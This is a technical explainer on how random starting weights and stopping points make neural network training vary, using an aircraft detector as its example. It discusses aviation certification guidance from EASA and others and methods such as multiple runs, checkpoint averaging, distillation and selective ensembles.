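This works well for the detector's tracking program but badly for its neural network. If the program must drop a track that the camera has not confirmed for two seconds, a reviewer can find and read the lines that do so. But whether the detector finds a glider depends on the network's weights. The code that runs the network only multiplies, adds and compares numbers, and the same code would run a network that detects nothing.

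In *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023) explain why engineers can't trace the weights. A network has millions of them, and different subsets matter for different inputs, so nobody can isolate what one weight contributes. The engineers didn't derive the weights from physics or a requirement, as they would the numbers in a conventional flight controller. The layers between input and output represent the input image in ways people can't read.

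Random starting weights make tracing even less useful. If engineers could trace a weight to a requirement, the weight in the same position would probably do something else after retraining from new starting weights, because the order of the neurons is arbitrary.

The evidence an authority expects depends on how much harm a failure could do. In an example from Durand and colleagues, a wrong reading of the aircraft's pitch is catastrophic and is allowed at most once in a billion approaches. A camera system's failure to detect the runway is less hazardous because other systems also guide the aircraft, so it is allowed once in 10,000 approaches.

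### The W-shaped process

Aircraft engineers usually draw development as a V. They work down from the requirements for the whole aircraft to individual pieces of hardware and software, then back up through tests at each level. EASA and Daedalean added a second V for machine learning in 2020, which makes a W. As Cima and colleagues describe the process, the detector's engineers would go through these steps:

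1. They write the requirements for the system and for the network within it.
2. They collect and label pictures and divide them into training, validation and test sets.
3. They choose the performance measures, the candidate architectures, the strategy for selecting a network, and the training hardware and software.
4. They train and validate networks repeatedly until they have a single best one.
5. They evaluate that network on the test set.
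6. They convert it to run on the aircraft's computer.
7. They check that the converted network still performs as required.
8. They confirm independently that they used the data correctly, and then verify the requirements for the whole system.

EASA calls this approach learning assurance. Evidence about the data and training serves part of the purpose that traced code serves in ordinary software. The starting weights and stopping point belong to steps 3 and 4, where engineers may train dozens of networks before keeping one.

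### What EASA asks about training

EASA turned these steps into detailed objectives in a series of concept papers. The papers are not law, but they show manufacturers what the agency is likely to expect. The 2021 paper, *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications*, already listed the "stochastic origin" of trained models as a difficulty. It covered only Level 1, where a system assists a person.

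The next issue, EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, came out in March 2024. At Level 2, which EASA describes as the start of "human-AI teaming", the system makes decisions or takes actions automatically under human oversight. The detector that only advises a pilot would be at Level 1. If it fed a flight computer that took avoiding action while the pilot supervised, the whole system would be at Level 2 or above.

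The 2024 paper has 15 objectives for managing, carrying out and verifying training. These bear most directly on repeatability:

| Objective | What the manufacturer should do | Relevant detail |
|---|---|---|
| LM-02 | Set requirements for training | Include the strategy for the starting weights, the hardware and software, the training settings, and acceptable levels of stability |
| LM-05 | Document the result of training | Keep the curves of the loss and the error, and the validation results |
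| LM-07-SL | Provide evidence that the training process is reproducible | Choose a type of model that is not so complex that its results vary widely |
| LM-11 | Analyse the stability of the learning algorithm | Consider changes in the training data, and possibly random starting weights |

A strategy for setting the starting weights doesn't have to include their values, so a manufacturer could meet LM-02 and still get a different network from each seed.

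None of the 15 objectives mentions a stopping rule. The patience or the planned number of epochs would count as a training setting under LM-02. EASA remarks that developers usually select the model with the lowest validation error. With the curves from LM-05, a reviewer could see that the engineers kept the model from epoch 205 instead of epoch 45. But if someone stopped the run by hand, no objective specifically requires them to explain why.

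"Reproducibility" in LM-07-SL seems to have a statistical meaning. EASA suggests estimating how much a type of model varies by retraining it on different samples of the data. It doesn't ask for identical weights in these objectives. Under LM-08, the manufacturer measures this variation during development as the variance of the error. This measure can miss differences that a pilot would notice, because ten detectors with the same error rate would show no variance even if they got different tiles wrong.

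A manufacturer could close this gap under LM-11 by training several networks from different seeds and comparing their decisions. EASA mentions random starting weights there only as a source of instability that manufacturers "may" consider, and leaves them to define the measures and acceptable levels. The detector's engineers could, for example, require that ten networks trained from different seeds disagree on at most 3% of tiles, and that each network find 95% of the gliders when the sun is low.

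### What a guarantee covers

Objective LM-04 asks for a generalisation bound, a limit on how much worse the network may do in operation than in development. A classical bound of this kind holds for every network with a given architecture at once, whatever its starting weights or stopping point. If $G$ is the gap between the two error rates and $n$ the number of training examples, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

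$$G < \sqrt{\frac{d\,\ln(2n/d) + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that networks of this architecture can label in every possible way. If $d$ is a million, the engineers would need about 124 billion training pictures to guarantee a gap of at most one percentage point. EASA accepts that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks, and allows manufacturers to derive a bound from a large test set instead.

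A test-set bound is much tighter because it applies only to the networks that the engineers actually tested. Suppose they test $k$ finished networks on $n$ independent examples and keep one. By a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{true error} < \text{test error} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(k/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 10,000 test tiles, one network and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is 1.2 percentage points. If the engineers test networks from 80 seeds, or 80 checkpoints of one run, and keep the best, the margin grows to 1.9 points. This is why Cima and colleagues warn that engineers must carefully control how they evaluate several models on the test set.

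The margin also applies only to the networks that the engineers tested. After retraining, they have to test again, and EASA notes that they may need new test data if they used the earlier results to improve the network.

EASA's guidance excludes networks that keep learning in operation. A manufacturer must confirm that the system can't do this, so the weights can change only through a new round of development on the ground.

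### The state of the rules in late 2026

EASA has begun to turn this guidance into formal specifications, publishing its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes the requirements as independent of any particular technology and meant for all sectors of aviation. Because they are general, EASA still has to adapt them to separate areas such as aircraft design and air traffic control.

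A second proposal is meant to do that, and EASA planned to issue it in 2026, according to AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025). EASA (2026) did not include it in the list of recent work it prepared for a conference of aviation authorities in September. The same month, Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reported that the agency was moving towards requirements for specific domains.

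In June 2026 EASA also released a proposed third issue of the concept paper and invited comments until 12 August. EASA says this issue adds techniques, including reinforcement learning, and covers Level 3, where a person may supervise from a distance or not be present at all.

The industry standard is also unfinished. Working groups from the European association EUROCAE and the American association SAE are writing it together, as ED-324 and ARP6983. In late October 2026, the European group's web page, *WG-114*, still listed it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. Supporting information and worked examples are due in mid-2027.

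On that page, EUROCAE describes AI systems as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities". For the detector, this is true of training but not of the network in flight. Two papers from the same company disagree on whether an authority should examine the training or the network in flight.

### Frozen weights or a repeatable run

The company is Xwing, which has been developing an autonomous cargo aircraft in California. Both papers treat the network as fixed in flight and propose testing it on a certification dataset, a test set that developers never see. They differ on how much of the network's training history a certification authority needs.

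In *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems*, Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues (2023) want a record from which engineers can rebuild the network "byte for byte". The record would include the training code and everything the code depends on, the seeds, the starting weights, the datasets and the test results. They tried this on a network that detects other aircraft, much like the one in the cockpit example. They switched on repeatable arithmetic in TensorFlow and recorded the versions of the code, data, software libraries, graphics processors and drivers for each run. The network started from pre-trained weights and trained for 50 epochs on 724 images.

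Gariel and colleagues say that a network's behaviour depends on the training code, the starting weights, the training data, the code that runs the network and the input image. Their list doesn't include the stopping point, which is harmless if the training code fixes it, for example at 50 epochs. But if an engineer picks a checkpoint by looking at the training curves, the record also has to include that choice.

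Durand and colleagues argue that an authority needs much less. They consider the certification dataset and whatever is necessary to build the finished network (its architecture, settings and weights) "sufficient". They compare this with the approval of hardware, where an authority tests what a part does. Because the same training data could produce many different networks, they see no need to certify how one of them was trained. They still recommend recording seeds, starting weights and training data, but as good internal practice.

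They followed that practice themselves. They trained their runway detector in a fully repeatable PyTorch run planned for up to 90,000 steps, and kept a checkpoint from around step 50,000, where the validation loss was lowest. So the disagreement is only about what a manufacturer has to show, not about how to train a network.

EASA's view is closer to that of Gariel and colleagues. In its conference paper, EASA states that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop it". But its guidance leaves some room for the other view. Under LM-03, a manufacturer must qualify the training hardware and software according to how much the safety argument relies on them. If that argument relied only on independent tests of the finished network, the training environment would matter less.

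### A first approval

When an authority first approves the detector, Durand and colleagues have the better argument about performance. Tests of the installed weights show how well they work. Repeating the training run produces the same network with the same faults, so it adds nothing to the test results.

Their two items are not quite enough, even by their own standard. They want the manufacturer to confirm that nobody used pictures from the certification dataset during development. Neither the finished weights nor the certification dataset can establish this, so an authority would have to compare the dataset with a record of the training and validation pictures. A repeatable training run would make that record much more convincing, because an auditor could check that the declared pictures produce the installed weights.

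Showing a low failure rate through testing also takes many trials. If a detector made no mistakes in $n$ independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. To show that it fails at most once in 10,000 approaches, the manufacturer would need about 30,000 approaches without a failure. Durand and colleagues' certification dataset had 3,488 images from nine flights.

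They therefore also rely on simulation. Their program picks simulated approaches likely to reveal failures, fits a simple statistical model to the results, and uses that model to estimate the overall failure rate. In a deliberately short demonstration, the estimate was 0.58% of approaches, or 58 times the limit. A longer search could give a better estimate, but the result would still depend on how well the simulator reproduces real light and weather. Evidence about the training data and the stability of the training process is useful when tests leave that much uncertainty.

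### A retrained version

Suppose the authority has approved network A, and the engineers retrain it with more pictures of gliders to get network B. Durand and colleagues would consider B a new product that has to pass the same tests. Retesting protects against a version that is worse overall, but it wouldn't reveal 140 new errors in places where pilots have learned to trust A, because B could pass with fewer errors in total.

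An authority could find those errors without repeatable training. The manufacturer would only need the weights of both networks, which it could run on the same recorded flights. These are the frozen weights that Durand and colleagues want to keep. But the authority would have to ask for the comparison, since a test of B alone doesn't include it.

Repeated attempts are a more serious weakness. A training method might usually produce detectors slightly below the required standard, each with a 10% chance of passing the certification test by luck. If the engineers retrain with ten seeds and submit every network, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or 65%. Durand and colleagues keep the certification pictures away from developers, but the developers learn the results and can try again. An authority that saw only the successful weights and the dataset wouldn't know about the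 other attempts. A complete log of runs, like the one Gariel and colleagues propose, would include them.

After an update, repeatable training lets the engineers rebuild A and confirm that their tools still work as they did, at least while they have the same type of hardware. It also lets them show that B came from the pictures they declared. But repeating B's training exactly doesn't show how much of the change from A is due to chance.

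To find that out, they have to train several versions of B with different seeds. Neither paper makes this a condition of approval. EASA's objective on the stability of the learning algorithm comes closest, and it would be most useful for a retrained version. An authority should probably ask for the old and new weights, a log of every run, and results from several seeds if the manufacturer plans to update the detector regularly. If the detector will never change, the finished weights and proof that the test data were independent would be most of the evidence it needs.

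### Approving a change in advance

Since the end of 2022, American law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration to approve a medical device together with a predetermined change control plan, which can cover retraining. In its guidance for AI software, completed in December 2024, the agency asks the manufacturer to describe the planned changes, explain how it will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. If a later change stays within the approved plan, the manufacturer doesn't need to apply again.

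A plan like this makes the retraining procedure part of what the authority approves. For the detector, it could specify the number of seeds, the stopping rule, the test flights and the largest acceptable number of new errors. It could also limit how many times the engineers may try before they must report a failure. The authority would never examine the retrained networks itself, so the procedure's limits would have to be strict enough to reject bad ones.

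The EU's AI Act also requires a new assessment when a high-risk system is substantially modified after approval. If the system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. The provider's documentation must cover the training methods, the data and the main design choices. A careful provider would record the seed and stopping rule there, although the Act doesn't name either.

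These requirements apply to aircraft through aviation law. Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's basic aviation regulation, and EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 in response to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. In late 2025, most of the rules for high-risk systems in general were still due to apply from August 2026 or August 2027, according to the Council of the EU. The Act has since changed, and *Europe's AI Rules Are Changing Again* (2026), an article from the trustworthy AI research project THEMIS 5.0, gives 2 December 2026 as the date from which new rules apply.

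The Act also requires high-risk systems to "perform consistently" throughout their life, but this refers to their accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Two versions of the detector could therefore both meet the requirement but miss different gliders. A pilot who needs to know which gliders the new version misses would have to rely on the aviation rules for that.

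## Ways to reduce or bound the dependence on starting weights and stopping points

Whatever an aviation authority requires, the detector's engineers can measure how much networks trained with different seeds and stopping points differ, change the training so that the networks differ less, or have the system withhold an answer when they disagree.

### How many runs it takes to find a fault

Suppose 10% of training runs produce a detector that misses most gliders in a low sun. If the runs are independent, the chance that none of $n$ runs has the fault is $0.9^n$. Five runs miss it with probability 0.59 and 25 runs with probability 0.07. To find a fault that affects a share $p$ of runs with 95% confidence, engineers need

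$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

runs. For $p = 0.1$ this gives 28.4, so they need 29 runs, and for a fault in 1% of runs they need 299. They also have to recognise the fault when it occurs. If they check only overall accuracy, all 29 detectors may look fine.

The same formula gives an upper limit on the fault rate when every run is clean. At 95% confidence, the limit is 45% after five clean runs and 11% after 25. If one run in the series has the fault, engineers need 46 runs instead of 29 to show that the rate is at most 10%.

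Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, propose that anyone who publishes a fine-tuned model should report such a limit, together with the number of runs, the number that failed and the score that counted as a failure. They surveyed the documentation of 300 widely downloaded language models. None reported how often training fails, and only three reported results from more than one run.

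They also trained language models to detect made-up answers, using 36 combinations of model and training set size and 59 runs of each. In one combination, most runs scored about 0.97, but about one in five fell below the required level, and several did little better than guessing. The average score lay between these two groups, and almost no runs scored near it.

Failures of this kind also occur in training from random weights. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes eight runs of a language model that differed only in their starting weights and the order of the data. Five reached a similar quality and three were clearly worse, although the training settings were ordinary. Eight runs are too few to measure the failure rate, which could plausibly be anywhere between 9% and 76%.

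### Where the advice to make 25 runs comes from

Ahmed and colleagues write that stable estimates often require 25 or more runs, and cite two papers for this. *Variability and reproducibility in deep learning for medical image segmentation* (Renard, Guedria and colleagues, 2020) recommends only "several trials". In *Unreproducible Research is Reproducible*, Bouthillier, Laurent and Vincent (2019) trained ten image network designs with ten seeds each on six data sets. They found that the ranking of the designs often changed with the seed, especially on easy data sets, but did not set a minimum number of runs.

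Ahmed and colleagues credit the explicit recommendation of at least 25 runs to *On Reporting Robust and Trustworthy Conclusions from Model Comparison Studies* (2023), by Gundersen and three colleagues. That paper deals with experiments in which one model is only slightly better than another, so its recommendation is for comparing models. Engineers looking for a rare fault should calculate their own number of runs.

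The right number of runs also depends on the claim. Finding no significant difference between a few runs doesn't show that a new training method is as good as the old one. To test for equivalence, Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, require the whole confidence interval for the difference to lie within a margin chosen in advance. In their example, with a margin of 0.01 on a scale where 1 is perfect, two runs per method gave only about a 3% chance of confirming equivalence. An 80% chance required 12 runs per method, even if the methods were exactly equal.

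A larger test set can't replace these runs. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance between runs and $v$ the variance due to the limited test set, the average of $n$ runs, each tested on its own sample, has the variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2 + v}{n}.$$

More test pictures reduce only $v$, but more runs can't replace varied test conditions. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) compares two types of network that learn tasks in a simulated grid world. Detecting a ten-point difference in the share of runs that learn the task takes 93 seeds, and a five-point difference takes 369, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number. But because the study had only 64 test maps, no number of seeds would have been enough to support some claims about performance on new maps. Similarly, testing thirty versions of the detector on one sunset flight would reveal little about how it performs at other sunsets.

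### Gentler training

The easiest way to make runs more alike is to change the training settings. Large steps early in training enlarge small differences between runs, so a longer warm-up or a lower learning rate gives them less chance to grow. Kwok and colleagues lowered the loss barriers with a longer warm-up but did not remove them. They did not measure how many individual answers became more stable.

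Lower learning rates can reduce accuracy, as Ly and Gong found, but they can also prevent some runs from failing. *Where Does Randomness Matter in Neural Cellular Automata?* (2026) studies small networks that draw a picture by repeatedly updating each cell of a grid from its neighbours. With two of the seeds, the network failed to draw a flower at a learning rate of 0.002 but succeeded at 0.001 and 0.0005. These seeds were chosen because they had failed, so the result doesn't show whether lower learning rates would make failures less common overall.

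Engineers can also remove the arbitrary order of the neurons by sorting each layer according to a fixed rule or by searching for the order that best matches an earlier network. This makes the weights easier to compare and takes only some computation after training. It can't reduce churn, because reordering the neurons doesn't change the network's answers.

### Averaging checkpoints

Near the end of a run at a constant learning rate, the weights fluctuate around a minimum, so the choice of stopping point is partly a choice between random fluctuations. Weight averaging replaces the weights of one checkpoint with the mean of several:

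$$\bar w = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{t_k}.$$

In the linear regression example, suppose the learning rate is 0.1, each step adds independent noise, and engineers average ten checkpoints taken 500 steps apart. In a direction with $\lambda_i = 1$, the fluctuations at different checkpoints are practically unrelated, so averaging reduces their typical size by 68%. When $\lambda_i = 0.01$, 61% of a fluctuation remains after 500 steps, so neighbouring checkpoints are similar and the reduction is only about 43%. When $\lambda_i = 0$, averaging changes nothing because every checkpoint still has the starting value.

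Averaging within one run therefore reduces the influence of the stopping point, but much of the seed's influence remains. Averaging across runs works only if there is no loss barrier between them. It fails for the two successful absolute-value networks, whose average outputs zero for every input. Kwok and colleagues cite work that averages networks from different runs or tasks. Late checkpoints of pre-trained models are promising starting points for this because networks fine-tuned from them often have no barrier between them.

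Averaging requires only storage for the checkpoints and some time to test the result, and the aircraft still carries one network. Engineers should check the benefit on their own detector, for example by comparing the churn between two averages that end 500 steps apart with the churn between the last checkpoint in each average.

### Staying close to the installed network

A more direct way to limit changed decisions is to train the new network partly on the old one's outputs. This is a form of distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another. If $y$ is the correct answer, 1 for an aircraft and 0 for none, and $p_{\text{old}}$ is the old network's probability of an aircraft, the new network trains towards

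$$(1-\lambda)\,y + \lambda\,p_{\text{old}}.$$

The weight $\lambda$ determines how much the old network's output counts toward the training target. Suppose the old detector gives a probability of 0.9 to a tile that contains only a bird. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the target is 0.45, and a new network that learns it will correctly report no aircraft. With $\lambda = 0.6$, the target is 0.54, and the new network learns to repeat the mistake.

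When the old network is right about a tile, the mixed target stays on the correct side of one half. Training on this target therefore discourages new errors, but a high $\lambda$ also preserves confident old ones. Bansal and colleagues had this problem when they trained a new model to imitate its predecessor. The added computation is one pass of the old network over the training pictures.

Distillation also passes on to every later version some of the behavior that the first network acquired by chance. If network A relies on clouds because of its seed, its successors may learn to do the same. Engineers should therefore compare several networks before installing the first one.

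### A loss function that penalises variation

Ahmed and colleagues tried to build stability into the loss function. They add two terms to the usual cross-entropy loss $L_{CE}$:

$$L = L_{CE} + \lambda_s\,\big|L_{CE} - L_{\text{prev}}\big| + \lambda_v\,\frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}|}\sum_{j\in\mathcal{C}}\mathrm{Var}_j.$$

The first added term penalises a change in the loss from its value in the previous epoch, $L_{\text{prev}}$. In the second, $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of classes in the mini-batch, and $\mathrm{Var}_j$ measures how much the network's score for class $j$ varies between pictures of that class. For the detector, the second term would encourage similar glider scores for all pictures of gliders.

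The first added term acts much like a change in the learning rate. The gradient of the first two terms together is $(1+\lambda_s)\nabla L_{CE}$ when the loss is higher than in the previous epoch and $(1-\lambda_s)\nabla L_{CE}$ when it is lower, so training takes larger steps when the loss has risen and smaller steps when it has fallen. Neither added term compares the network with one from another seed, so any agreement between runs is an indirect effect.

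Ahmed and colleagues trained three image networks on each of two data sets with 20 seeds. They report that the spread of accuracy fell by 12% to 77%, while average accuracy changed by at most half a percentage point. With a larger network, ResNet-32, the spread increased. In time series forecasting, the change in spread ranged from a 28% reduction to a 20% increase.

The largest reduction was for ShuffleNet-V2, a small network, on CIFAR-100. The standard deviation of accuracy fell from 0.30 to 0.07 percentage points, but that of the cross-entropy loss rose slightly, from 0.017 to 0.020. On 10,000 test pictures, 0.07 points is seven pictures. If errors were independent between pictures, as in Jordan's analysis, such a small spread would mean that one network is right and another wrong on only about 1% of pictures, although each gets about a third of all pictures wrong. Measuring churn would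 show whether the networks agree that closely, but Ahmed and colleagues report only the spread of accuracy and loss.

They also chose the weights of the two terms separately for each network and data set, by training with several seeds and comparing test accuracy. The image data sets had no separate validation set, so the reported reductions are probably somewhat overstated. The engineers would need many training runs to find out whether this method helps the detector, and they could use the same runs to build an ensemble.

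### Voting

An ensemble is a group of networks whose outputs are combined by averaging or by a vote. Suppose 80% of training runs would produce a detector that reports an aircraft in a certain tile. Two single networks disagree on that tile with probability $2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 32\%$. If each version of the system instead takes the majority vote of 11 networks, the probability that two versions disagree falls to about 2.3%. Voting doesn't help when runs split evenly, because two versions still disagree half the time.

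Ensembles can also make explanations more consistent. Suppose each network's saliency scores are the sum of a part that all runs share and an independent part specific to the run. If the scores of two single networks have a correlation of $\rho$, the averages over two separate groups of $n$ networks have a correlation of

$$\frac{n\rho}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

In Black and colleagues' experiments, $\rho$ was 0.28 for the German loan networks, which would give 0.85 for groups of 15 under this simple model. Real networks need not fit the model, but explanations in the experiments did become more similar as the ensembles grew. On average across the data sets, ensembling doubled the agreement on their main measures.

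Eleven networks need a lot of computation for a system on an aircraft. They take 11 times as much as one network to train and, unless the engineers shrink them, 11 times as much to process each picture in flight.

### Withholding an answer when the vote is close

Black and colleagues' selective ensembles address the tiles on which voting fails. The ensemble counts the votes for the two most popular answers, then uses a two-sided binomial test to calculate the probability of a split at least as uneven if each network independently had an equal chance of giving either answer. If that probability is at most 5%, the ensemble gives the more popular answer. Otherwise, it abstains.

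With ten networks, nine votes to one is enough:

$$2 \times \frac{1 + 10}{2^{10}} = 2.1\%.$$

Eight votes to two isn't enough:

$$2 \times \frac{1 + 10 + 45}{2^{10}} = 10.9\%.$$

An ensemble of five networks always abstains at this level, because even a unanimous vote has a probability of $2/2^5 = 6.25\%$. With 20 networks, a vote of 15 to 5 is enough, so a larger ensemble can decide with a smaller share of the votes.

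The test ensures that, for every input, the ensemble has at most a 5% chance of giving an answer other than the one most training runs would give. If the ensembles abstain on a share $\beta$ of inputs on average, two of them give different results on at most $2(0.05 + \beta)$ of inputs, counting an answer from one and an abstention from the other as different.

Opposite answers are much rarer than these limits suggest. Even on a tile where runs split evenly, there is only about a 1 in 4,300 chance that one ensemble of ten votes at least nine to one for an aircraft and another votes at least nine to one against.

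The table shows Black and colleagues' results when only the starting weights varied. The second column gives the share of test cases on which at least two of 24 single networks disagreed.

| Data | Single networks disagree | Ensembles of 10 abstain | Ensembles of 20 abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| German loans | 57.0% | 29.1% | 16.5% |
| Doses of a blood thinner | 9.8% | 5.0% | 3.1% |
| US incomes | 8.7% | 4.3% | 2.4% |
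| Taiwanese loans | 8.2% | 3.9% | 2.3% |
| Brain recordings | 6.0% | 2.6% | 1.4% |

Two selective ensembles never disagreed on a test case that both answered. Abstaining usually lost few correct answers. On the US income data, an ordinary vote of ten networks was right in 84.3% of all cases, and the selective ensemble answered correctly in 82.0%. The vote was therefore right in only about half of the 4.3% of cases in which the selective ensemble abstained.

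Where ensembles abstained often, as on the German loans, abstaining also made the remaining explanations more consistent, because it removed the most unstable cases.

A unanimous vote can still be wrong, for example if all ten detectors learned to rely on clouds. The binomial test measures only whether the answer depends on the seed.

Engineers could instead let a single network abstain when its own confidence is low, which takes much less computation. But Black and colleagues cite earlier work in which a network's confidence did not reliably indicate whether networks from other seeds would agree. Retraining might also change which inputs the network abstains on. *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification* tests a classifier that withholds uncertain predictions. All its results come from one training run with unrecorded seeds, and it acknowledges that only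 repeated runs could show whether a similarly trained classifier would work as well.

When the detector abstains, the cockpit display must not show the sky as empty. It could show a separate symbol for "possible aircraft", but this could easily distract the pilot. Black and colleagues' ensembles of 20 networks abstained on 3.6% of pictures of clothing. At that rate, the detector would abstain on one or two of the about 46 tiles in every 12-megapixel picture. The tracking program would have to drop possible aircraft that don't persist, and the engineers would need to test whether it also drops real gliders.

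### Fixing the stopping rule in advance

With any of these methods, engineers can still choose the checkpoint that happens to look best. They can prevent this by writing down the stopping rule before training starts, including the score, how often to calculate it, the patience, how to treat ties and the maximum number of steps. Any of Prechelt's criteria would work, as long as nobody changes it after seeing the results.

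Specifying an epoch that worked well before isn't enough, because the gain may not carry over to another run. *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026) examines detectors of unusual graphs (networks of connected points, such as molecules). Choosing each run's best epoch using the test answers raised every detector's average score by at least two points over both of the rules it was compared with. For two of the detectors, however, the epoch that was best for one seed gave a worse score with another seed than the last epoch did.

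A fixed stopping rule can also leave different runs with very different networks. *Physics-Guided Multi-GSO Spectral Filtering for Degradation-Aware Automotive Radar Point-Cloud Detection* describes a car radar detector retrained with two new seeds. One run stopped at an earlier minimum of the validation loss, and its network scored about five points lower on clean data than the other run's but lost less performance when the researchers added disturbances to the radar signal. Engineers should therefore record where each run stopped and test the resulting network under difficult conditions as well as good ones.

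Keeping the other checkpoints lets a team see how much the choice of stopping point mattered. In the study of neural cellular automata, one failed run ended after 8,000 steps with a network whose picture died out completely, but a checkpoint from step 1,053 of the same run drew a usable flower. An engineer with only the final weights couldn't have known that the run had produced a working network earlier.

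The engineers could use the same flights to test the detector's chosen checkpoint and the five checkpoints on either side of it. If the chosen one misses 6% of gliders and its neighbours miss between 5% and 7%, the stopping point has little effect on the miss rate. If some neighbours miss 14%, the chosen checkpoint's low miss rate may be luck, and the engineers should test it on new flights before relying on it. They should also report the churn between these checkpoints.

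### When repeated runs are too expensive

Training a small network many times is practical. Ahmed and colleagues' 280 runs on small photographs took about 230 hours on graphics processors, including some searches for settings, so 29 such runs would take about a day on one processor. A detector that processes larger pictures would take longer to train, but its developers train it many times during development anyway.

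For the largest language models, even a second full training run may not be feasible. Developers can still repeat the fine-tuning, which takes far less compute, but this doesn't show how much the results depend on the pre-training seed. They can also study smaller models, though the findings may not apply to larger ones. Choi and colleagues found that a training set-up that never failed on one task failed in most runs after they adapted it to a related task.

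A developer who can do only a few training runs should at least state how weak the resulting evidence is. If three runs all succeed, the failure rate could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. Testing the finished model thoroughly is then more useful than making claims about how reliably the training works.

### Explaining an ensemble

An ensemble may give steadier explanations that are harder to use. Suppose five of ten detectors rely on wings and five on clouds. The average explanation gives wings and clouds equal importance, which describes none of the ten networks, although another ensemble of ten would probably give a similar average. An engineer tracing the features and circuits behind a decision also has to analyse ten networks instead of one.

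Averaging the members' gradients gives a correct saliency map for an ensemble that averages their scores, because the average of the gradients is exactly the gradient of the combined score. If the members vote instead, a tiny change in the picture usually changes no votes, so the gradient of the result is almost always zero. Black and colleagues' averaged maps then describe the members' scores, not the vote. To explain the vote, engineers can remove the cloud from the picture and count how many votes change.

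The engineers could train a single network to imitate the ensemble, and then they would have only one network to explain and run. But that network would have its own starting weights and stopping point, so they would have to measure again how much its answers and explanations vary with them.

### When disagreement between runs is useful

Making runs more alike also makes them more likely to miss the same aircraft. Suppose an aircraft carries two detectors and alerts the pilot if either one reports another aircraft, and each misses 5% of the aircraft in its view. The pair misses 5% if both detectors miss the same aircraft, but 0.25% if their misses are independent. Two runs of the same training method are likely to fall in between. For example, if they disagree on 5% of the tiles that contain aircraft (a churn of 5%), both miss 2.5%. Using two detectors this way also causes more false alarms,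 because an error by either one is enough to trigger an alert.

Renard and colleagues describe variability as a possible "blessing" for this reason. They cite a system for outlining brain lesions that gave better results by merging three models than by using one. Kwok and colleagues combined the disturbed and undisturbed copies of their networks. For image networks trained on CIFAR-10, combinations were more accurate when their members' internal activity differed more. Fine-tuned vision transformers, another type of image network, did not show this pattern on CIFAR-100, so more diversity doesn't always improve an ensemble. Varied runs are also useful as training partners for cooperative agents.

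Different seeds provide only limited protection, because all the networks learn from the same pictures and can make the same mistakes. If the training pictures contain no gliders in a low sun, detectors trained from ten different seeds may all miss them. Training the second detector on pictures from other flights, or giving it a different sensor, is more likely to make the two detectors err in different situations.

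A system can meet both the need for varied errors and the pilot's need for predictability, because the pilot sees only the combined result. Engineers can keep the networks within each version diverse and test whether the combined alerts change from one version to the next.
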